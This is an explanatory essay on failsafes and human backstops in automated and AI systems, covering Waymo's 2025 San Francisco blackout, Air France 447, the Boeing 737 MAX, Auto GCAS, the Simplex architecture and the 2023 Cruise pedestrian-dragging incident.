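# Failsafes in AI systems and the human as backstop

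## What a failsafe is and why people are used as one

A failsafe is a provision that limits harm once a system has failed or can no longer cope. Engineers fitted failsafes to lifts, trains and boilers long before AI systems existed. Like the designers of those machines, the designers of AI systems cannot foresee every situation their systems will face, so AI systems need failsafes too. A failsafe can be a mechanism, such as a brake that engages when the power fails, but developers of AI systems often rely on a person to take over, as a pilot does when the autopilot disconnects.

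Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had people in that role on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a junction with a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes also sends a question to a remote employee before it crosses. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in questions created a backlog that delayed some answers. Some cars stopped short of the junction with their hazard lights blinking, while others stood in the middle of it as traffic swerved around them. Waymo suspended the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and resumed a day later.

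At a later City Hall hearing, Waymo disclosed that about 70 people are on duty at any given time to help its cars worldwide (CBS News, *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*). Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) put the fleet at more than 2,500 cars. There were 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. Accounts of the cause differ. Waymo described a backlog of questions, while CBS News reported that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. More staff would help with a backlog, but they couldn't answer a car that has no connection.

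A car in that position can go ahead on its own rule and risk being wrong, stop, which is harmless at the kerb but hazardous in the middle of a junction, or wait for a person, which works as long as somebody answers. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about regional outages so that they cross junctions more decisively, which presumably means with fewer requests to remote staff. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, drew nearly the opposite lesson. She told reporters that remote staff exist precisely for the moments when the system does not respond as it should, and that the federal government should make operators keep backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August, when the service was in 15 US cities, that the cars still keep meeting situations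 for which they have no script.

### Robustness, security and failsafes

A failsafe comes into use when a system's robustness and security are not enough. Robustness is the ability to keep working acceptably under errors, faults, attacks and unfamiliar conditions. Security is protection against people who try to break, mislead or misuse the system, so it overlaps with robustness to attacks.

The usual definition of risk makes the difference easy to see. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, take theirs from ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics of road vehicles: risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. For a rough calculation one can split it like this:

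expected harm per trip = probability of failure × expected harm once the system has failed

Robustness and security make failures less frequent, while a failsafe reduces the harm a failure causes. In an invented example, a warehouse vehicle meets a situation it cannot handle on one trip in 10,000 and injures someone in half of those cases, which makes 5 injuries per 100,000 trips. Halving the number of failures would leave 2.5 injuries. Adding a brake so that only one failure in twenty injures someone would leave 0.5, and doing both would leave 0.25.

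The calculation assumes that the failsafe works as well in an emergency as it does normally. In San Francisco it did not, because the outage knocked out traffic lights across a large part of the city at once and overwhelmed the people whose job was to help the cars through those junctions.

### Stopping and carrying on

Most failsafes are designed to bring a system to a safe state, a condition it can reach and hold with acceptably low risk, such as a car parked off the road. In a lift, electric current holds the brake open against a spring. If the current fails, the spring closes the brake and holds the cabin in place, so the passengers are stuck but don't fall. Engineers call a system that stops in this way fail-safe.

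An aircraft in flight has no safe state to switch to, since shutting off its flight controls would be disastrous. Airliners with electronic controls therefore carry several computers in parallel. If some fail, the others keep flying the aircraft, if necessary with simpler control rules and fewer protections against pilot error. This is called fail-operational design because the system keeps working, perhaps with reduced function, until the aircraft can land.

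Usage varies, and Stolte and colleagues wrote their taxonomy because so many authors used these words without defining them. For a given combination of faults *f*, they assign a system a value *o(f)*:

- *o(f)* = 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function
- *o(f)* = 0 if it is in a safe state but has ceased to provide its function
- *o(f)* = −1 in every other case

A value of 0 makes the system fail-safe for those faults, and −1 makes it fail-unsafe. In their scheme, a system with a value of 1 is fail-operational if its remaining performance is at least as good as the normal performance of a faultless system, and fail-degraded if it is worse. An aircraft flying on simpler control rules with fewer protections would therefore be fail-degraded. Other engineers also count a minimal level of service as fail-operational, and that broader sense is enough for a designer who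 has to choose between having the system stop and having it carry on.

Two points in the taxonomy matter more than the labels. First, a label applies only to a particular combination of faults and a particular part of the system. Stolte and colleagues give the example of electronic steering with two motors. A motor that goes slack when it fails is fail-safe on its own, but whether the car can still steer properly depends on the strength of the other motor. Second, nobody can judge whether a state is safe without considering the surroundings. An automated car that cannot finish its trip goes to what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", which Stolte and colleagues point out may still be too risky to count as safe. A robotaxi stopped with its hazard lights on meets a lift engineer's idea of a safe stop, but it is not safe in the middle of a junction with an ambulance behind it.

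Their scheme also assumes a fault, but an AI system can get into trouble when nothing is broken. Every system has operating limits, the conditions it was designed for, which in driving are called the operational design domain. A failsafe for an AI system has to handle conditions outside those limits as well as broken parts. One option is an automatic fallback, a simpler or separate mechanism that brings the system to a safe state without human help. Stolte and colleagues describe one called Safe Halt, from a German research project. Besides the planned route, the normal driving software produces an emergency path and a maximum speed along it, which Safe Halt uses to make an emergency stop.

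### The European guidelines of 2019

The demand that AI systems have some kind of failsafe entered European policy with the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). A High-Level Expert Group of 52 people wrote the guidelines. CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, described the members as coming from technology companies, NGOs and academia. The group's draft of December 2018 made technical robustness one of two components of trustworthy AI, because people who have not mastered the technology can do harm even when their intentions are good. The final version, published after more than 500 comments, has seven requirements, including "technical robustness and safety".

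The group split that requirement into four parts. PANELFIT, a European project on the law and ethics of information technology, lists them as resilience to attack and security; a fallback plan and general safety; accuracy; and reliability and reproducibility. Most of this is meant to prevent failures, while the fallback plan covers what happens after one.

The guidelines give two examples of a fallback. The system can switch from a statistical procedure, which uses a model learned from data, to a rule-based one, which follows fixed rules written by people. Or it can ask for a human operator before it continues. PANELFIT's *Checklist*, adapted from the group's own, adds that whoever is responsible should define and test the fallback plan and set the thresholds that trigger it. Waymo's cars had something like both examples. They had a written rule for dark signals but also sent a question to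 a person, and that second step caused the delays. Neither example specifies how long the operator has to respond, what they know of the situation when asked, or what the system does if no one replies.

The best reason to use a person as a failsafe is that people can make sense of situations for which nobody wrote a rule. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that human oversight is meant for the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove, and that many fields now regard it as a critical and "perhaps final" safeguard. The EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Other reasons have more to do with history. An ordinary car already has a driver, so safety engineers could count on them as a layer of protection, and Stolte and colleagues observe that it is harder to argue that a vehicle is safe without that layer. Waymo explained its confirmation requests as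 a precaution from its early deployment. Public trust is another reason. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that people in the Bay Area do not trust robots enough to give them control in an emergency, but he thought that less human interference would make things safer. None of these reasons is evidence that the person will manage when needed.

### Supervisors and standby persons

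A person can act as the backstop either as a supervisor, who must watch the system continuously and step in unasked, or as a standby, who may do other things but must take over when asked. This difference is central to the driving automation levels defined by SAE International, an engineering body that writes standards for the car industry. Its current framework, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels, three of which matter most for failsafes.

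| SAE level | Who drives while the feature is on | Who acts when it cannot continue | The person's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed; the driver watches the road | The driver, with or without a warning | Supervisor |
| 3 | The system | The person, on request | Standby person |
| 4 | The system, within its operating limits | The system | No duty to take over |

*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, distinguishes level 2 from level 3 by saying, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". The line between levels 3 and 4 is less sharp than the table suggests. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the standard's 2021 edition allows for some automatic fallback at level 3 and some alerts to the people on board at level 4. According to SAE International, a level applies to the feature in use, not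 the car. The same driver may therefore be a supervisor on one stretch of road and on standby on the next, and has to know which role applies.

A handover is the transfer of control between system and person, in either direction. At level 3 it starts with a takeover request, the system's signal that the person must take control. SAE International has called this a "request to intervene", and the term in UN vehicle rules is "transition demand". The outcome depends on two lengths of time. Takeover time runs from the request to the person's first deliberate control action. The time budget runs from the request to the moment when harm can no longer be avoided. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car sends its request 10 seconds before the last point at which braking can prevent a collision. A person who acts after 6 seconds has 4 seconds to spare, provided that the first action is the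 right one. A person who needs 12 seconds, however skilled, acts too late to be a failsafe. A supervisor may get no request, and so has to notice the trouble before acting.

That Saturday, the car kept driving itself and passed a single decision to Waymo's remote staff. This is called deferral, and it is a more limited step than a handover. These robotaxis work at level 4, where the table gives nobody a duty to take over, but whether they got through a dark junction could still depend on a person's reply. A feature's level is therefore a poor guide to how much it relies on people in practice.

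### Handover among the aims of oversight

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using the system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Oversight succeeds to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a person who is merely present does not count as oversight under this definition.

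They distinguish three aims, in what they regard as rising order of difficulty:

- Handover: people take over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence.
- Error detection: people spot inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. One of their examples is a radiology department where a tool scores head scans for signs of bleeding and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. The obstacle here is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough.
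- Synergy: people correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, up to the point where person and system together do better than either would alone.

Handover is the main concern for a failsafe. A radiologist who improves on a working tool adds quality, whereas a failsafe has to work when the tool can no longer help. Handover is ranked as the easiest aim, but I would not take that to mean it is easy. A standby person may have only seconds to understand a situation they were not following. A supervisor who gets no warning must detect the error before taking over, and detecting errors is ranked as the next harder aim.

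Gaube and colleagues also list the conditions that must be met before a person can do any of this. The relevant information must reach the person, who must notice it and read it correctly. The person also needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action must be available that works in the circumstances. That last condition includes how often people have to intervene. Waymo's arrangement failed on this point during the blackout, when remote employees received too many questions of the kind they could answer on an ordinary day. The most serious warning from Gaube and colleagues is about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, because everyone else then believes that a human is in control.

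## What the autopilot comparison shows and where it fails

Airline pilots are the usual model for a person who takes over when an automated system can no longer handle a situation. Investigators have reconstructed some failures of this arrangement almost second by second, so aviation is useful for learning what goes wrong. But pilots in cruise have advantages that drivers, clinicians and office workers mostly lack.

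### What an autopilot does and how it disconnects

An autopilot moves an aircraft's control surfaces to hold targets the crew has chosen, such as an altitude and a heading. A companion system, the autothrust, adjusts the engines to hold a speed. Together they can correct for turbulence, but the crew decides whether to fly around a storm.

The pilots also have to keep watching. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French air accident investigator's account of the loss of Air France Flight 447, cites operating instructions that describe monitoring speed, altitude and other basic readings as the only guarantee of the flight path. In the terms used for cars, a pilot at the controls is a supervisor who also gets an alarm, so the comparison fits a person on standby poorly.

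Pilots can disconnect the autopilot themselves. US regulations require a quick-disconnect control on both control wheels, within easy reach of each pilot (eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*). SKYbrary's *SE032* recommends designing autopilots so that a pilot can also override them by pushing or pulling hard on the controls, and so that they do not disconnect while properly correcting a deviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took up these recommendations in its guidance to manufacturers, *AC 25.1329-1C, incl. Change 1* (2016).

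An autopilot also disconnects by itself when it runs out of usable data. On the Airbus A330, the type used for Flight 447, guidance computers compare three sources of air data and exclude one that differs too much from the other two. If fewer than two valid sources remain, the autopilot disconnects. A warning light comes on, a red message shows that the autopilot is off, and the crew hears a sound called the "cavalry charge". If the autothrust disconnects too, engine power stays at its last setting and a chime sounds every five seconds until a pilot takes over the thrust. The guidance bars, which show a pilot how to steer, disappear from the displays.

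An autopilot that loses its data stops flying the aircraft at once, and the alarm sounds at the same moment. The crew has only as long to respond as the aircraft can go without correction. A car at SAE level 3, by contrast, is supposed to keep driving for a while after it asks the driver to take over.

### Air France 447

Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board, including three pilots so that they could take turns resting. Shortly after 2:00 UTC, the captain left the cockpit, leaving two copilots at the controls at 35,000 feet in an area of tropical storms. The copilot in the right seat was flying while the other monitored.

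At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The pilot flying said, "I have the controls." The aircraft rolled about 8 degrees to the right within two seconds. The pilot countered with large sideways movements of his sidestick and also pulled it back, which raised the nose to 11 degrees.

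Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the monitoring pilot said they had lost the speeds. He read out some of the system messages, noticed that the aircraft was climbing and asked his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

A stall warning had sounded briefly in the first few seconds. It started again 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and continued for 54 seconds. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and the remedy is to lower the nose. The pilot flying set full thrust and kept pulling back. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and began to fall. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, it was descending at roughly 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still up. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and everyone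 on board died.

Much of the automation worked as intended. The flight control system rejected the faulty air data "as designed", according to Flight Safety Foundation, but the same logic also switched the controls from what Airbus calls normal law to alternate law. Normal law prevents a stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back, while alternate law provides only a warning. A single fault therefore put the pilots in charge and removed the protection against stalling, the mistake they then made.

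The displays did little to help the crew. According to BEA, the monitoring that triggered the switch to alternate law was meant to react to events such as iced probes, yet the crew got no message that the airspeed was unreliable. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that flying too fast was the main danger. The guidance bars reappeared by themselves and indicated a slightly higher nose position as the long stall warning began.

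The stall warning also had a flaw. Its sensors need enough airflow to give a valid reading, so it was designed to switch off when all the measured speeds were below 60 knots. As a result, it stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the pilot flying later pushed the nose down, which was the right action, the speeds became valid again and the warning resumed.

The crew's misunderstanding began with the first alarm. They noticed that the autopilot had disconnected before they noticed the faulty speeds, and they never applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning while it sounded. They may not have identified it, because another alarm had sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may have believed the plane was going too fast, since he said he had the impression of speed, and he cut the thrust to idle and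 tried to extend the speedbrakes.

It is harder to say how much of this was particular to these pilots. BEA considered surprise normal for any crew and could explain the first, excessive pull on the stick. It could not establish why the pilot flying kept pulling, but offered several possibilities, including stress and his earlier wish to climb. When BEA studied other flights that had lost their speed readings in cruise, it found that almost all the crews who heard a stall warning thought it surprising and irrelevant. None of the crews carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. Those flights did not end in disaster, which suggests that pilots often survive this failure more because cruising flight is forgiving than because they follow the procedures.

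The original fault was also brief. The left speed display was wrong for 29 seconds, and all three displays agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was close to its highest point and losing speed. The crew needed to do very little during that minute, but they could not have known that the fault would end so soon.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On Flight 447, the automation disconnected and left the pilots with a problem they did not understand. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the automation kept working against the pilots. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

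The system involved was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up when it was already flying at a steep angle to the air. MCAS countered this by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It was not an autopilot and worked only while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

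*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, issued in September 2019 by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, clearly shows the weaknesses of MCAS. A high reading from either of two sensors could activate MCAS, so one faulty sensor was enough. Pilots could stop or reverse the nose-down movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading persisted, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

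On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's control column began to shake as a stall warning, and the speed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew brought it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. In the last six minutes, MCAS acted more than 20 times, and the pilots did not fully counter the final few movements.

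A human backstop had worked against the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight, which had a different crew. They too countered several nose-down movements, and then the captain used two cutout switches, which stop both the pilots' electric commands and the automatic ones from reaching the stabiliser's motor. When he moved the switches back to normal, the problem returned, so he set them to cutout again and flew the rest of the way with manual trim.

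The Ethiopian crew also appear to have used the cutout switches, but the stabiliser was already out of position and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. The recorded data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutout position about half a minute before impact. MCAS then acted again and the nose went down.

#### The assumed pilot response

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. In 2012 the FAA had told manufacturers to assume that pilots would act immediately against such forces, so the forces would not last long.

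On that basis Boeing classed an unintended activation as "major", a milder category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The category determines how strict the requirements are for the equipment, procedures and training. An optimistic assumption about how people will respond can therefore lower the standard a machine has to meet, which may make it need human intervention more often.

Boeing tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator, but it moved the stabiliser without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. The test pilots felt the nose drop and the column grow heavier, but they did not face the shaking column or the conflicting speed and altitude readings that the airline crews faced at the same time. The NTSB found that the crews on the three flights responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

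The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Where a safety assessment for the 737 MAX assumes that pilots will respond immediately and correctly, Boeing should consider every alert and indication that could accompany the failure. It should then change the design, procedures or training where needed to make wrong responses less likely and less harmful. The NTSB wanted the same for other US airliners and asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators. It also called for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots and changes to the guidance that permits those assumptions. It wanted standards for tools that show a crew which action to take first, and it wanted the FAA to then require those tools on aircraft.

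The NTSB compared these crews with the crew of Flight 447, who also faced a series of messages that did not lead them to the right procedure. Better training might have helped in each case, but the NTSB's recommendations put much of the burden on manufacturers, who choose what a crew sees and hears when something fails.

### When the machine is the backstop

Aviation also has automatic systems that step in when the pilot fails. The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents a pilot from flying a working aircraft into the ground, for example after losing consciousness or becoming disoriented. Such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

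Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's position and path with a map of the terrain. Host reports in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* that when a collision is imminent, the F-35A's system prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does not respond, the system takes control, steers the aircraft clear and hands control back. Defence Blog reported that pilots can override the F-16 version.

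The system entered US Air Force service in late 2014, according to Lockheed Martin's *F-16 Fighting Falcon*. By May 2020 the company credited it with saving 10 pilots and 9 aircraft. Tal Galor, the head of Lockheed Martin Israel, gave the latest count as at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. These figures come from the manufacturer and do not show how often the system intervened unnecessarily. The US Navy has enough confidence in the system to begin fitting it to two of its own types of jet, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

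Auto GCAS and MCAS can both move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. MCAS was dangerous because it could also act on one faulty reading and resume after the pilots had countered it. Auto GCAS prompts the pilot first, intervenes briefly and gives control back. Its task also suits a machine, because the ground does not move, the system has a map of it, and steering away from it is nearly always right. Auto GCAS can do this even when the pilot is unconscious.

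Garmin Autoland can land some smaller aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly. After a passenger presses a button, the system chooses an airport, announces the emergency by radio, lands and stops on the runway. Unlike Auto GCAS, which returns the aircraft to a pilot who may have recovered, Autoland has to bring it to a safe state with nobody able to fly.

### Testing the comparison

**Altitude gives pilots time.** A car at 120 km/h would cover nearly 9 km in the time between the autopilot disconnecting on Flight 447 and the impact. The crew had much less useful time than that. The long stall warning began after 46 seconds, and continuing to pull on the stick after that point made recovery uncertain or impossible. Altitude helps mostly because a slow or clumsy first response does little harm. A driver entering a bend has no such margin, so drivers' takeover times have to be judged against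 the seconds available.

An airliner has two trained and licensed pilots, who qualify on specific aircraft types and take regular checks. On Flight 447, the monitoring pilot noticed the climb and asked for a descent, but he could not easily see what his colleague was doing with the sidestick, and at one point each took control without announcing it. A second person is a useful check only if they can see what the first is doing and the two agree on who is in charge. Most drivers have no trained second person with them, and their licence covers cars in general, not the automated feature they are using.

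**Pilots rehearse procedures.** All three pilots of Flight 447 had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous training season. The exercise did not include the system messages that filled their displays that night, and the related emergency manoeuvre was taught at low altitude. BEA thought these differences might explain why the pilots did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure. Rehearsal helps only to the extent that it resembles the real failure. A clinician may have practised for a cardiac arrest many times but never for a diagnostic tool that starts giving wrong scores.

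Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, so a crew can usually stray from its course or altitude for a while without hitting another aircraft. Controllers can also supply information. The first officer of the Lion Air flight asked a controller for the aircraft's altitude and speed because his own instruments disagreed. No one keeps other traffic away from a driver whose car has just handed over control.

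The other three settings typically compare with the cockpit as follows, though individual jobs vary widely.

| What pilots have in cruise | Car driver | Clinician | Office worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to recover | Often seconds | Seconds in an operating theatre, hours for a routine scan | Ample if the action can wait, none once an irreversible action has gone through |
| A trained and licensed colleague | Usually none | Often within reach, though perhaps busy | Sometimes a colleague, rarely one with a licence for the task |
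| Rehearsed procedures | Rarely for the automated feature | For medical emergencies, less often for software failures | Rarely |
| Managed surroundings | No | Partly, since staff can prioritise patients | Partly, if other work can be paused |

Of the pilot, the driver and the office worker, the driver is the worst placed to act as a backstop, although people most often make the autopilot comparison about cars. The office worker may be better placed than the pilot in one respect, because a payment can usually wait while someone checks it, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying. The comparison can therefore make the driver's task look easier than it is and the office worker's look more rushed than it needs to be.

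Some of the lessons do not depend on altitude or licences. Whatever disables the system may also deprive the person of information, as the ice did when it affected both the autopilot and the speed displays. Fog can likewise block the view of both a car's camera and its driver. A designer who counts the person as an independent layer of protection has to check for such shared causes. An alarm should report that automation has stopped and, if the system has detected the cause, include it.

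The 737 MAX also shows that when a person overrules a system, the decision should last without their having to repeat it every few seconds. They also need to know what will still be wrong after they switch the system off. When the Ethiopian crew did so, the stabiliser was already out of position and stayed there.

Manufacturers should test their assumptions about how people will respond to a failure just as they test a sensor or a brake, because those assumptions are part of the design. The test should put ordinary users through every alarm and misleading display that the real fault would produce. Until those users have shown that they can cope, having someone there to take over is not a good reason to rate the failure as less severe.

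## Set the operating limits and choose the safe state

A designer can plan a takeover only after deciding when the system should stop doing its normal job and what should happen then. The work has four steps, each of which uses the results of the one before:

1. List the hazards.
2. Write down the operating limits.
3. For each limit, state what will show at run time that the system is leaving it.
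4. For each way of leaving the limits, name a safe state and a route to it.

### From hazards to limits

A hazard list starts from the harm and works back to what the system does. In STPA, a hazard analysis method from MIT, the analyst takes each action the system can perform and considers how it could cause harm. The system might fail to act, act when it should not, act too early or too late, or stop too soon or carry on too long. For a robotaxi that pulls over to the kerb when something goes wrong, the analyst would list a car that stays in a fast lane, a car that pulls over across a cyclist's path, a car that starts to pull over after its steering has failed, and a car that stops halfway with its rear still in traffic. These are hazards of the failsafe, and a designer who thinks only about normal driving will miss them.

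The operating limits should include only conditions in which the designers have evidence that the system keeps such hazards acceptably rare. California's rules for driverless cars mention area, road type, speed range, weather and time of day. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) allows operation within its mapped service areas on every type of road from freeways to driveways, at any speed limit and hour, and in all rain and fog. It firmly excludes only driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. Waymo can tighten the limits for some or all of its cars at any time, and it designs the cars to be able to reach a minimal risk condition if they meet conditions outside the current limits.

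Such broad limits allow a useful service, but they don't help much in recognising hazards. A flooded street falls within "all rain", and a freeway lane closed for roadworks is still part of a freeway. Both situations led to recalls in 2026. Each limit should be specific enough for a tester to tell whether the car has crossed it.

### Signs, safe states and routes

Some limits are easy to observe. A car can compare its position with a map and its speed with a set maximum. "Widespread" snow is harder because someone has to turn the word into a measurement, such as the share of the lane that appears white in camera images. For each limit, the designer should record the signal, the threshold, how long detection takes, and what the system does if the signal is missing. A broken sensor should normally count as a crossed limit, since the system can no longer confirm that it is within its limits.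 Statistical tests for unfamiliar inputs can add a general alarm, but they don't replace specific signals for known limits.

The signal that a system has reached its operating limits may have to come from outside it. Under California regulations described by Sierra Daily News, local emergency officials can send manufacturers of driverless cars a temporary no-entry zone. Driverless cars may not enter the zone, and any already inside must leave. The system therefore needs a way to receive the message and a route out for cars that have to leave.

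For each safe state, the designer should plan how the system will get there, estimate how long that will take, and list what it depends on, such as steering, power, a phone connection or a gap in the traffic. A car that has lost its side cameras may be unable to cross two lanes to reach the kerb, so it needs a second option, such as slowing down in its lane. The designer should also decide how long the system can stay in the safe state and what must be true before it leaves.

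Driving off after a stop can be dangerous too. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that in rare cases a stopped car could set off again after losing track of a person lying right beside it (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, 2025). If a collision had put the person there, a separate system would detect the impact and alert remote staff.

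### Kinds of automatic fallback

The simplest fallback is to stop. It suits a lift, a factory robot or a program that sends payments, as long as nothing gets worse while the system is idle.

Another safe state is to hold the last safe output, as the Airbus autothrust does with engine power. Holding works while the situation stays roughly the same, so the designer should set a time limit after which the system does something else. Holding can also be right when the system loses sight of a signal it was following. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported a recall that followed a collision at a junction. A Waymo car had followed a police officer's directions, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A car that an officer has told to wait should keep waiting when it can no longer see the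 officer.

A system can also reduce its function, for example by driving more slowly in fog or refusing one class of request while handling the rest. The designer has to check what else is lost with that function, as stall protection was on Flight 447.

Switching to a simpler, verified controller keeps more of the service going, but takes the most engineering. The last option is to hand the work back to a manual process, such as a paper form or a nurse's own assessment. The system can withdraw and open the form automatically, but the result is safe only if enough people are there and still know how to do the work.

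A system can combine these options. For example, a car may slow down at the first sign of trouble, continue under a simpler controller to the next exit, and then stop.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s so that engineers could use new control software without proving it correct. Many aerospace engineers call the general approach runtime assurance. An advanced controller does the normal work and can use any software, including a neural network that nobody can fully verify. A trusted controller does much less, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe. A switch, which they also verify, repeatedly checks the system's state and selects which controller's commands reach the motors and brakes.

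The switch has to act while the trusted controller can still recover the system. A vehicle travelling at full speed one metre from a wall has not hit anything yet, but its brakes may no longer prevent a crash. The switch should therefore check whether the present state is recoverable, meaning that the trusted controller could keep the system safe from there on, rather than whether it is harmless. The advanced controller may stay in charge only if every state it could reach before the switch can next take effect is recoverable.

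For a vehicle that only has to avoid a fixed obstacle straight ahead, the rule fits on one line. Let *v* be the speed, *a* the greatest acceleration the advanced controller could command, *b* the braking the trusted controller can guarantee, and *T* the longest delay before the brakes respond. The switch must act when the distance to the obstacle falls to

*vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)² / 2*b*

The first two terms give the distance the vehicle covers during the delay in the worst case, where the advanced controller accelerates. The last term is the braking distance from the higher speed the vehicle has reached by then.

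An invented warehouse vehicle moves at 2 m/s, can accelerate at 1 m/s², brakes at 2 m/s² and has a delay of half a second. The formula gives a switching distance of about 2.7 metres. The vehicle needs only 1 metre to brake from 2 m/s, but a switch set at 1 metre would act too late, because the vehicle could travel 1.125 metres during the delay and hit the obstacle before the brakes respond. If the floor is wet and the brakes slow it at only 1 m/s², the vehicle needs 4.25 metres, and with the switch still set at 2.7 it will hit the obstacle at almost 1.8 m/s. The guarantee holds only on a dry floor, so "dry floor" has to be one of the operating limits, with its own sign and fallback.

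The switch also needs a rule for returning control to the advanced controller. If it did so as soon as the distance exceeded 2.7 metres, the two controllers could alternate several times a second. Designers usually require a larger margin, such as 4 metres held for a few seconds.

The F-16's Auto GCAS has much the same structure, with the pilot in place of the advanced controller, but it only has to avoid the ground. A person who steps out 1.5 metres in front of the warehouse vehicle leaves the trusted controller no room, however good the switch is. The guarantee covers only events that fit the designer's model, which may assume that people never walk faster than a certain speed or appear closer than a certain distance. It also depends on the switch having correct information. If both controllers and the switch use the same camera, a dirty lens can make all three fail.

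Simplex also needs a trusted controller that brings the system to a safe state. Braking to a stop is enough in an empty warehouse aisle, but the right choice is less obvious on a public road.

### When stopping is unsafe, and when moving is

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. It stopped, then tried to pull over at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

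The car was following its failsafe. A Cruise spokesperson said in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise's driverless cars over safety concerns* (2023) that the car had detected a collision and tried to pull over "to avoid further safety issues". According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), one part of the software decided whether to pull out of traffic or stay put after a collision, based on factors such as where the impact was, who was involved and how severe it seemed. That night it wrongly classified a frontal impact as a side impact, so it chose to pull over.

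Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said that with the update the car would have stayed where it was. It estimated that the flaw could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is too rare for ordinary road testing to reveal reliably. Before the recall, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the cars' performance and saying that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise had ceased operations by the time NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the federal investigation.

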